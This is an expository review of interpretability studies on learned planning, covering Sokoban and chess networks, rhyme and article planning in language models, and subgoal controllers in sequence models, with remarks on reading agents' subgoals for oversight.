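The network evidently has one set of channels that stores routes and another that extracts the next move. To test how separate they are, the researchers erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute it. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels, which include the eight read-out channels, reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

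This is good evidence about where the plan is stored. It reveals little about how important the read-out is, because the network recomputes the next move at every step and loses little when the move's old value disappears. Direct editing shows that the read-out matters too. Changing the channels that spread the chosen move over the board made the agent take a different move in 99.7% of cases, compared with 86.3% for editing the box's path.

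The long-route levels show that researchers can change the plan and the agent can still carry it out. A full double dissociation would also require forcing a wrong move through the read-out channels and checking that the stored route stays the same, apart from any changes the new position requires. The paper reports how often the forced move succeeds but not what happens to the route.

There are also signs that storage and read-out overlap. All eight read-out channels are in the last network layer, whose output goes back into the first layer at the next tick, so a disturbance there could reach the plan. At least one of these channels also has more than one function, since it marks the agent's position at the beginning of a step and carries the signal for "left" at the end. "Storage" and "read-out" are still accurate names for two functions, even though a single channel can have several.

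The box and agent channels may be the clearer analogue of a planner and an executor. The box channels represent what has to happen on the board, and the agent channels derive the agent's path from that. However, the researchers can't yet explain how the network decides which box to move next, which is the closest thing in Sokoban to choosing a subgoal, or why it sometimes switches between boxes halfway.

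### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers first found this kind of evidence in a transformer that plays chess. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search, which explicitly tries out moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, so that it proposed moves in a single forward pass. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Unlike the DRC network, it learned from the results of tree searches, so its look-ahead may be a compressed imitation of a planner.

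The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4, which is the third move counting both players' turns. For each puzzle, they slightly altered the position so that the solution no longer worked. They then patched the network's activity on the altered position into its processing of the original, one square at a time.

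At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination. One attention head seems to carry information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting one of its connections to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

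Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only for difficult tactical positions like these, and they followed only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested moves further ahead. The fifth move had a measurable effect in most types of puzzle, while the seventh could be read from the network only weakly and seems to be near the limit of its look-ahead. In positions with two about equally good continuations, disrupting the third move of one often made the first move of the other more likely, so the network takes both into account.

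The effects varied widely with the geometry of the position and with whether checkmate was near. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the third move goes to a different square. Cruz concludes that the evidence can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may matter less than it seems for whether the network has a planning level, because patterns that represent future moves and change the current one already do part of what a planner does. But specialised patterns are less likely to work in unfamiliar positions.

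Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) later found, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, that Leela can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. They passed the activity at each layer through Leela's output stage to see which move that layer favoured, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. The third move's square mattered as before, and a probe identified that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The last layers had mostly replaced forcing moves, often sacrifices, with quieter ones.

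Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of these lost solutions. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. This probably explains much of the loss, but in a separate set of puzzles the steered network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so the steering must do more than recover solutions the network had already found.

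### Judging the networks by the five tests

| Test | DRC network in Sokoban | Leela in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Passes, up to about 50 steps ahead | Passes for the third move, more weakly for later ones |
| Use | Passes | Passes in tactical puzzles |
| Stability | Largely passes | Doesn't apply across moves |
| Dissociation | Half shown | Half shown |
| Direction | Plausible from the weights, not compared both ways | Not tested across moves |

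The stability result for the DRC network is the most informative for computer-use agents. Erasing the previous step's path channels caused a large drop in performance, which shows that the network keeps a plan while the individual moves change. If it rebuilt its route from the board at every step, the erasure would have had little effect. Leela, as Jenner and colleagues studied it, processes each position separately, so it has to rebuild any plan at every move.

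Leela's look-ahead can be intact while its choice of move is wrong, but nobody has shown that researchers can change what it looks ahead to without harming the rest of its move selection. The DRC network provides the opposite evidence, since researchers can change its plan while leaving its execution intact.

The DRC network's kernels carry information from the box's route to the agent's steps, which is the direction of influence expected of a planning level. The evidence lacks a comparison with the reverse influence, measured by how much a forced step changes the route beyond what the agent's new position requires.

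### What does not carry over

Researchers knew where to look for planned moves in the Sokoban and chess networks because each square has its own place in the memory of DRC, the Sokoban network, and its own token in Leela, the chess network. A computer-use agent's planned step, such as "edit the delivery address", has no corresponding square. The agent might represent it at the words of the request, at the latest token or across many positions, so researchers would first have to find where it is represented.

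The games also require very little skill in execution. A Sokoban agent that knows its next move only has to select one of four actions, and the network can have a separate channel for each. An agent that uses a computer has to choose where on the screen to click and what text to type, so it could plan correctly and still miss a button. Sokoban has almost no equivalent of this error, so even a complete double dissociation there would test only a very simple kind of execution.

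The DRC network also differs from a transformer in being recurrent. It applies the same kernels repeatedly before each move, which suits a path that grows square by square. In a transformer, each layer has its own weights, and the computation runs again only when the model writes another token. Recurrence can't be essential to planning in Sokoban, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which isn't recurrent. Leela also looks ahead without recurrence, though only over a few moves.

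Both games also have a fixed goal, which is to put the boxes on the targets in Sokoban and to checkmate the opponent in chess. A computer-use agent receives a different request each time and has to derive its subgoals from that request, which neither network had to learn to do.

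## Look-ahead inside language models

A language model has no board with a fixed place for each future move, so researchers looking for a plan inside one need text where they can predict where a plan would appear. Rhyming couplets work well because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, and the words before it have to lead up to it. A model could write most of the second line ignoring the rhyme and search for a fitting word at the end, or it could choose a rhyme at the line break and write towards it.

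### Candidate rhymes at the line break

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic carried out the first study of this question in 2025, on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey's team gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it could complete with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" (recounted in Maar, Paperno and colleagues, *What's the Plan?*, 2026).

To read the model's activity, they used a transcoder. This is an extra network that learns to imitate one part of a network layer, the part that works on each position separately. In its simplest form it computes

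$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $h$ is the input to that part of the layer and $\hat{m}$ is the imitation of its output. The list $z$ is much longer than $h$, but most of its entries, called features, are zero on any given input. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, such as a particular word. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and can then change its value and let the model continue. Lindsey and colleagues used a more elaborate version that spans several network layers.

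"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features made the model end on other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. Inserting "green", which doesn't fit the context, made the model produce that word instead of a rhyme. The interventions also changed the words earlier in the line. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

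This meets the strict definition of planning, since the same features affected both the last word and the words that prepare for it. But Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Three later studies of open models seem at first to disagree. One reports that this kind of planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters, another finds that it seldom extends far ahead, and the third finds that only one of 14 models uses a rhyme stored at the line break.

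### Two places to change the rhyme

Maar and colleagues used steering, which needs no transcoder. They took ten families of rhyming words and used 85 first lines per family to make steering vectors that point from one family to another. They then added each vector at a single token. In one example, the first line ends in "a bird's wing", and the unsteered model continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

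Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models tested, and most of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produce a correct rhyme. Steering at the newline token right after that word had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

The newline result is more informative than the last-word result. Steering at the last word usually works in the lower network layers, where the activity probably still reflects mainly which word the model has read. Changing "wing" towards "-ight" there may have the same effect as replacing the input word. The model would then rhyme with the replacement even if it did not process the rhyme until the end of the second line. The newline token has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there has to come from an earlier position.

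Ma and Rui compared the two places in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first fitted linear probes to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from token frequency, but in couplets, probes at the newline did far better. In the largest model of each family, the newline probes also clearly beat probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B.

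Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use this information. They wrote five pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and a copy ending in "fear". They patched the activity at one token from one line into the other and let the model write 20 continuations for each pair.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word worked in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30. At about the same point, patching the newline began to work. Its effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the continuations took on the other line's rhyme (95% interval 48–78%). Ma and Rui call this a handoff, because control of the rhyme moves from the word to the newline. In the other 13 models, patching the newline had little or no effect. Even when they patched it at all layers at once, at most 7% of the rhymes changed, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the negative result.

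They also traced which attention heads do the copying in Gemma-3-27B. No single head had a measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how strongly the newline attends to the rhyme word and patched the top ones together. Patching the top three did almost nothing, but patching the top five redirected 46% of the rhymes. A stricter test, which passed on only what those five heads pick up from the rhyme word, redirected 57%, or about 90% of the effect of patching everything at the newline. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

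The percentages are rough, because success at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% among the five pairs. The evidence for the handoff is stronger, since a steering experiment with much more data showed the same shift, with success rates of 85% to 95% across layers 30 to 40.

Ma and Rui found that, of the models they tested, only Gemma-3-27B uses the newline. They didn't test Gemma2 9B, where Maar and colleagues found a similar effect. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than either Gemma model and shows no handoff.

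### Whether the earlier words prepare for the later one

A stored rhyme directs the line only if it also affects the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen looked at the simplest case, the choice between "a" and "an". They gave Qwen-3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should complete with "an accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14B model, the largest whose internals they examined, chose "an" reliably.

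In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is". Setting them to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in examples that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, and this worked in the 4B and 8B models too. Boosting random features didn't have this effect. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the test while preventing the "accountant" features from influencing other features, the effect mostly disappeared. The "accountant" features therefore seem to work through a further step that chooses the article.

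A second task shows what happens when this step is missing. The model is given a text saying that there were five dogs and four of them went away, and has to continue "Now there". Small models can get the number right and still write "there are 1 dog", because they don't use the number in time to choose the verb.

In couplets, even the 14B model did little of this preparation and began the second line mostly independently of the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with. Changing the sound features at the end of the first line made the 8B and 14B models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Their normal rhyming rate is also only moderate.

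To test whether the model prepares for a rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen took lines written with and without steering towards a new rhyme and removed the last word from each. They then had the model fill in the word while steering it towards the new rhyme. It found the new rhyme about equally often after both kinds of line, so the steered lines had apparently not been leading up to it. They did find features for one specific upcoming word in a small minority of couplets, usually where the ending needed a set phrase such as "in the night".

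Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They gave each model the second line it had written, without its last word or the first line, and had the model complete it. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. In a separate experiment with questions, steering a model at the question mark towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" also changed the article before the answer from "an" to "a".

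| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | Ma and Rui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they intervene | Last word, newline or question mark | The word before the article; end of the first line | Last word and newline, separately |
| How | Add an average difference | Turn features up or down | Patch from another line |
| What counts as planning | The later word changes, and the words before it make it likelier | The later word changes, and the words before it prepare for it | The rhyme follows the activity at that place |
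| Result | In all models from 1B up | Grows with scale, seldom reaches far | At the newline only in Gemma-3-27B |

These differences explain most of the disagreement. Ma and Rui ask where the information is when it takes effect, and all their models except the two smallest Qwen3 ones also respond to patching at the last word, as Maar and colleagues would expect. The remaining disagreement is about preparation. The words of a line can make a rhyme somewhat more likely, which is enough to pass Maar and colleagues' test. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering itself pushes the model towards the new rhyme after either line, which could hide such a small effect.

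Maar and colleagues' test may also pick up something other than planning. Lines that rhyme with "night" are probably often about darkness and light, so a steering vector made from them could change the subject as well as the sound. "Light" would then be a likely ending even without planning. The article in the question experiment avoids this problem because the choice of "a" or "an" depends on the answer's first sound, but the experiment tests planning only a word or two ahead. "Universal" is therefore a fair description of planning over very short distances. The evidence for preparation over a whole line of verse is good in a few examples from Haiku and weak in most open models.

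### Horizons beyond a line

The further ahead a study looks, the more its result depends on the baseline, because the text so far already indicates much of what comes next. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows this clearly. Four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories. Another model divided each story into events and labelled each event by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the outside world. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of later events.

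In every model, the probes did better than a guess based on how common each label is for at least the next four events, about a third of an average story. Jung and colleagues then fitted the same kind of probe to embeddings, which are vectors that summarise the text of the story so far. The probes fitted to the models' own activity did significantly better than these text-only predictors only for the next event. A story about two quarrelling sisters will probably contain more changes between characters, and a predictor can learn that from the text alone. A stronger text predictor might remove even the one-event advantage.

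The researchers also tried to steer the stories towards or away from changes between characters. In OLMo-3.1-32B, one setting raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points and the opposite lowered it by 24. In Gemma-4-31B, whose future events were the easiest to read, steering in either direction lowered the share, and much of the text degenerated. The steering in OLMo continued at every token, so it shows that a direction can change what kinds of events a model writes about, but not that the model had decided on the next event at the end of the last one.

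In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the coming paragraph from a language model's activity at the paragraph break before it, mainly using Llama-3.2-3B. One method inserts that activity into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty context and lets the copy continue writing. The other uses a linear map to convert the activity into a sentence-embedding vector, which a separate decoder turns into text.

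For comparison, the researchers gave the model an empty context plus the first few tokens of the real paragraph. Average similarity to the real paragraph was 0.43 for paragraphs decoded with the first method and 0.55 with the second. It was 0.20 with an empty context alone, 0.50 with five tokens revealed, and 0.82 with the full preceding text. So the paragraph break carries about as much information as the next five tokens, mostly the subject and few details. An attempt to decode an outline of the whole answer from the activity at its start recovered little beyond the general subject.

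Pochinkov and colleagues also asked when this information appears. They had Gemma-2-9B write two paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and then ancient Mayan architecture, and decoded the activity around the break. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model forms its plan for a paragraph just in time. That may be right, but the method decodes activity by letting a copy of the model continue the text from that point. In the middle of a paragraph about blockchain, the copy would naturally write more about blockchain, so the method could miss a plan for the next topic.

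In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on two tasks that require looking further ahead. In one, the models continue strings that follow an artificial grammar. In the other, they read a shuffled list of the connections in a network of numbered points and write a path from point 1 to point 2, for example "1 11 8 2".

Their method doesn't predict any particular fact about the future. It uses a separate network to compress the model's activity over the whole prompt into one of a limited number of codes, $Z_A$, and does the same for the activity behind each later token, $Z_B$. It then measures how much one code reveals about the other:

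$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This mutual information is zero if the two codes are unrelated. Its size depends on the choice of codes, so values are comparable only within one experiment. In the grammar task, it fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token ahead. In path-finding it stayed high, and for short paths the prompt activity carried more information about the second point along the path than about the first. That would make sense if the model worked backwards from the goal.

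Each path-finding prompt contained two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate points in common. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much the model's activity on the prompt revealed about the correct path it did not write, compared with the decoy. In models trained in the usual way, the activity revealed 7.60 times as much about the unused correct path as about the decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long. The network therefore treats the two differently, but this does not show that it holds the unused path in reserve. The prompt lists the connections of all the paths, so the difference may come from checking which ones lead to the goal, and no intervention tested whether the model could switch paths.

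Liyan Xu and colleagues studied how far ahead information about later steps extends in chain-of-thought reasoning, in a 2026 ICML paper. Jung and colleagues take those results, together with the path-finding ones, as a sign that the horizon depends on the task and on how far ahead the prediction is. A single number for how far ahead language models plan would therefore mean little.

### Useful now and useful later

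A network may also contain information about later text without having computed it for later use. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine distinguish "pre-caching", where a model computes something now because it will be useful later, from "breadcrumbs", where a model computes something to predict the next token and the result also happens to be useful later.

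Both are possible because of how training works. The total error $L$ adds up the prediction errors $\ell$ at all positions, so the signal that adjusts the activity at position $t$ has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_t} + \sum_{s>t} \frac{\partial \ell_s}{\partial h_t}$$

Training rewards a language model's activations at each position for helping to predict the next token and for helping later positions that read from them. The first reward alone would produce breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the next token that also happen to be useful later. Pre-caching, in which the model computes features specifically for later use, needs the second. As an example of breadcrumbs, a model describing dark clouds needs to represent the approaching storm to write the current sentence, and a probe could use the same activations to predict thunder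 two sentences later.

None of the decoding results rules this out. Jung and colleagues say so about their own probes, and the same is true of the paragraph decoders and the grammar task.

Hanna and Ameisen found a case in which decodable information about the future had little influence. They had models continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and fitted probes to the activity at the last token of the prompt. The probes predicted the animal fairly well in some models, with scores of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in Llama-3 8B. The researchers then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The model could still read the rest of the prompt, so the choice may depend on several positions. But the wording before the animal also showed no sign of preparing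 for it, since "a small, curious" fits a rabbit as well as a fox.

An intervention that changes the later word shows that the model uses the information, but the model might still have represented it only because it helps predict the next token. In the accountant experiment, the model needs to represent "accountant" at the word "is" in order to choose "an", so training on the next token alone would be enough to produce that representation. Yet the representation helps with "an" only because "accountant" comes later. The experiment therefore rules out an incidental link to the future, but it doesn't rule out ordinary next-token training as the explanation for that link.

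The newline in Gemma-3-27B is better evidence for pre-caching. In Ma and Rui's examples, the second line begins with the same words whichever rhyme follows ("and hoped that" after both "fright" and "fear"), so the rhyme seems to be of little use for predicting the token right after the newline. Yet five attention heads move information about the rhyme to the newline, and the end of the second line depends on that information. Maar and colleagues observed something similar in Gemma2 9B, where two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second but usually affect the output only towards its end. Ma and Rui caution that activity inserted by researchers can affect the output even if it plays no part in normal writing. That seems less likely here, because patching the rhyme word stops having an effect at about the layer where patching the newline starts to have one.

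The Haiku experiments support the same conclusion, since the candidate rhymes were active at the line break, before the words they affected. The path-finding results also suggest it, because representing the second point better than the first would be of little use to a model that only prepared for the next token. However, if the model works backwards, it needs the second point to find the first, and the case becomes similar to that of the accountant.

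### From a planned word to an agent's next steps

Planning a rhyme is a much smaller task than planning a change of address on a website. The model only has to write one word, about eight tokens ahead, and it receives no new input before then. An agent has to keep its subgoal through many new screenshots, and the subgoal is complete only when the site has saved the address.

The rhyme experiments show some separation between choosing an aim and carrying it out. A steered model can write a fluent line that ends on a different rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen also came close to showing the reverse. When they amplified the features that signal the approaching end of a line, all but the smallest model still found a rhyme but produced it more than two words early. This isn't a double dissociation of planning and execution, because timing a rhyme is closer to planning than to the skill of writing grammatical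 English.

These results also don't show where to look for planning in an agent. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and Maar and colleagues found different attention heads for rhymes and answers. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan case by case, where it reduces their training error enough to be worthwhile. They also suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the training text supplies the correct next word even after the model has predicted the wrong one. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own mistakes, so agents like Qwen-CUA may be under more pressure to plan than the models in these studies. Nobody has tested this by running the rhyme or article experiments before and after such training.

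The difference between the newline and the rhyme word has a counterpart in agents. Suppose an agent has to close a cookie banner before it can open the account settings. The click that closes the banner is the same whether the user wants to change an address or a password, so representing the subgoal at that moment would do little to help with that click. If patching the activity at that moment redirected the later clicks to the password page, the agent would be carrying its subgoal forward, as Gemma-3-27B carries its rhyme. But most of the open models went back to the rhyme word when they needed it, and an agent can go back to the user's request in the same way. Activity at the request would then control the later clicks, and a supervisor using a probe there would mostly learn what the user had asked for.

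## Subgoals that can be switched on inside a network

A probe that decodes "edit the address" from a computer-use agent may only be detecting the user's request. Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues at Google avoided this problem in their December 2025 paper, "Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning", by studying networks that receive no request. The paper is probably the most direct test so far of whether a model trained only to predict the next action and observation forms a subgoal level that researchers can locate and control.

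### Visiting colours in order

In the first of two tasks, an agent moves on a seven-by-seven grid with four walls and eight coloured squares. It has to step on certain colours in a certain order, and stepping on a wrong one ends the run. In the second task, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant does the same on a four-by-four board with four colours. The grid agent only picks one of four directions, but the ant has to set the torque on eight joints at every step. The ant therefore needs some skill in execution to reach a colour, while Sokoban requires hardly any.

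The training data are recordings of what expert agents observed and did. For the grid, Kobayashi and colleagues computed shortest paths. For the ant, they trained a separate agent by reinforcement learning and gave it extra hints about which way to go. The recordings don't include rewards, the order of colours, or markers showing where one subgoal ends and the next begins.

The network learns to predict these recordings by minimising

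$$L = \sum_t \big[-\log p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}) - \lambda \log p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t})\big]$$

where $a_t$ is the expert's action, $o_{1:t}$ is everything observed so far, and $\lambda$ sets how much predicting the next observation counts. The grid-world network is a small transformer, usually with six network layers, and the ant's is a recurrent network with eight.

The test tasks require combinations that the recordings lack. In the grid world, each of the 16 training orders consists of three pairs of colours from a fixed set (0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7), for example 0-1-4-5-2-3. The test order, 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-0-1-2-3, is twice as long and includes steps from 1 to 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 6 and 7 to 0, which are absent from the training orders. The ant's test order, 0-1-2-3, starts with a step from 0 to 1, which is absent from its training orders. A network that had only memorised whole sequences would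 fail both tests.

### Reading the current subgoal

Kobayashi and colleagues fitted linear probes to the residual stream at each depth to predict which subgoal the recorded agent was pursuing at that moment. In a six-layer grid-world transformer, accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through. The probes could still decode the subgoal near the output, although they did worse there in networks trained for more than 100,000 steps.

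A score of 50% is better than it looks, because no probe could get close to 100%. When the recorded agent sets off, red and green may lie in the same direction, and nothing in the past shows which one it is heading for. Guessing would score about 12% if each colour counts as a subgoal, or 25% if each pair does (the paper describes subgoals both ways). The 20-point jump in the middle of the network is more informative than the score itself. The first layers still hold little more than the view of the board, so the increase must come from something the network worked out.

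However, these probes read the subgoal of a recorded agent, and the network may represent that subgoal only because doing so helps it predict the recording. The probes don't show whether the network can act on the subgoal.

### Setting a subgoal with a matrix

To answer it, Kobayashi and colleagues inserted a linear controller at one network layer. For each subgoal $g$ there is a matrix $U_g$, which changes the residual stream vector $e_t$ at every step while that subgoal is in force:

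$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + U_g\, e_t$$

The researchers froze the network's weights and trained only the matrices, using the true subgoal at each step of a recording, to improve the controlled network's predictions of the expert's actions. Then they let the network act by itself and switched from one matrix to the next in the order a new task required. The controlled networks could complete longer sequences than any in their training data, including moves between colours that never appeared in the recordings.

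Ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the network is doing. With a matrix, the added vector depends on the network's current activity, so it can differ when the red square is to the ant's left and when it is behind a wall. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that the right steering direction for a robot generally depends on its physical state, because the same change of action has different effects in different places. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) similarly objects to using one constant vector for multi-step reasoning in language models, because the best direction changes from phase to phase.

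The extra flexibility makes the result harder to interpret, because a controller with more adjustable numbers could supply more of the behaviour itself. A steering vector has 256 of these numbers, one for each entry in the networks' vectors. The grid-world controllers use rank-16 matrices, which take about 8,200 numbers each, and an unrestricted matrix like the ant's has about 65,500.

### Where a subgoal can be read and where it can be set

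The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, even though probes could still read the subgoal near the output. This is probably because a probe can read whatever the earlier layers have computed, but a controller can change the action only through later layers, and few of those remain near the output.

Suppose a six-layer network works out "heading for red" by layer 3 and uses layers 4 to 6 to turn that into "move left". A probe at layer 5 could still detect "red", because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. But replacing "red" with "blue" at layer 5 would be too late, since layer 4 has already started preparing the move. Changing the activity at layer 1 might be too early, because layers 2 and 3 would work out "red" again from the agent's recent path. An edit around layer 3 should avoid both problems, because the subgoal is complete and most of the layers that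 use it have yet to run.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot models, uses a strict test of whether a feature can be set. It compares the steered model's actions with those the same model takes when its input really changes. For the address agent, this would mean steering the subgoal towards "change the password" and checking that the clicks match those it makes after a real password request.

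Reading a subgoal accurately from one part of a network doesn't guarantee that it can be set there. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives a language-model example where this couldn't be done reliably. In a pretrained robot model, however, Jeong and colleagues found that linear probing and linear steering both held up well against more flexible methods. Probes on coding agents tend to be most accurate at mid-depth, so the middle layers are a sensible place to try interventions, but probe accuracy alone doesn't show that they would work.

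The difference matters for oversight because a supervisor could read the current subgoal at many depths in the network but would probably have fewer places to replace a harmful one.

### The metacontroller

Someone had to specify the subgoals for the first controllers. Kobayashi and colleagues next trained a second, smaller network, the metacontroller, to discover the subgoals from the recordings. It reads the frozen base model's residual stream at one layer and writes back to it at the same layer.

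1. An encoder proposes a controller code $\tilde z_t$, a list of eight numbers.
2. A switching unit outputs $\beta_t$, a value between 0 and 1.
3. The metacontroller mixes the proposal with the code already in force: $z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$.
4. A decoder turns $z_t$ into a matrix $U_t$, which changes the base model's activity as before.

When $\beta_t$ is 0, the old code stays and the proposal has no effect. When it is 1, the new code takes over.

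During training, the encoder can use the base model's activity from the whole recording, including steps after the current one. The later steps are necessary because the first few steps towards red may look exactly like steps towards green, and only the rest of the recording shows which one the agent was heading for. The switching unit uses only past information, so it can also be used while the agent is acting.

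With access to the future, the encoder could cheat by passing on every coming action. A penalty in the training objective discourages this:

$$L = \sum_t \Big[-\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the error in predicting the expert's next action. In the second, $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the mean and variance of the distribution from which the encoder draws its proposal. This term is zero if the proposal is pure noise and grows as the proposal carries more information about the recording. When $\beta_t$ is 0, the proposal goes unused, so the encoder can propose noise without increasing the prediction error. The encoder therefore adds least to the second term, while still helping the base model, if it sends one informative code when the subgoal changes and then keeps it.

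Here is how this would work for an expert that visits red, blue and green in 14 steps. The steps are invented.

| Step | What the expert does | $\beta_t$ | Code in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets off for red | 1 | Red |
| 2–5 | Walks to red | 0 | Red |
| 6 | Leaves red for blue | 1 | Blue |
| 7–9 | Walks to blue | 0 | Blue |
| 10 | Leaves blue for green | 1 | Green |
| 11–14 | Walks to green | 0 | Green |

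At step 6, the new code replaces the old one completely: $z_6 = 1 \cdot \tilde z_6 + 0 \cdot z_5$. At step 7, $\beta_7 = 0$, so $z_7 = z_6$. If $\beta_6$ were 0.5, the code would be halfway between red and blue and might not stand for any colour.

The trained metacontroller behaved much like this. Its switching variable was nearly always close to 0 or 1. Kobayashi and colleagues plot three recordings for each task, and in these the variable rose when the expert changed subgoals. They describe the match in the ant task as essentially perfect. Nothing in training explicitly required sparse switching, as they emphasise, but the penalty strongly favours it.

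They then checked whether a code keeps its meaning in new situations. They collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a given colour and inserted them into other runs. Inserting a code at step 30, often while the ant was on its way somewhere else, raised the ant's success at reaching the intended colour from 23% to 36%. For the step from colour 0 to colour 1, which the ant's training never included, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes came from noisy sampling on different boards, so these gains suggest that the codes stand for destinations. But inserting a single code was far from reliable, since the ant still missed the intended colour most of the time.

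### Reinforcement learning on subgoals

The test tasks give a reward of 1 for completing the whole order and nothing otherwise. This makes ordinary reinforcement learning difficult, because a network that never succeeds gets no signal to learn from. Kobayashi and colleagues estimate that the pretrained network had about a one in a million chance of completing a test order by sampling its actions.

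In a method called internal reinforcement learning, a new policy replaces the encoder and chooses controller codes instead of actions, using only past information. The base model, decoder and switching unit stay fixed. The base model acts under each code until the switching unit triggers the next choice. In the example above, the policy would make three choices instead of 14. If every option were available at each choice, there would be $4^{14}$ (about 268 million) possible sequences of moves, but only $8^3 = 512$ sequences of colours.

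It also becomes easier to work out which choices earned the reward. For a run with reward $r$, the two kinds of learning update are roughly

$$r \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(a_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r \sum_{m=1}^{M} \nabla \log \pi(z_m)$$

with $T$ actions and $M$ codes. A simplified derivation in the paper, for a run with one subgoal, shows that updates based on single actions become noisier as the run gets longer, while updates based on codes don't.

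| Method | What differs | Success on the test orders |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | Learns to choose codes and keeps each until a switch | High |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Learns to choose single actions | Fails to learn |
| Forced switching | Chooses a new code at every step | Starts fairly well, but fails to improve |
| CompILE | Learns segments and codes from raw observations | Close to zero |
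| Base model not frozen | Trains the metacontroller and base model together | Close to zero |

All the alternatives had up to a million episodes. Kobayashi and colleagues adapted CompILE, an earlier method for splitting recordings into segments, to their networks. The ant's scores are relative to the expert's, and the expert completed only 70% of the test tasks.

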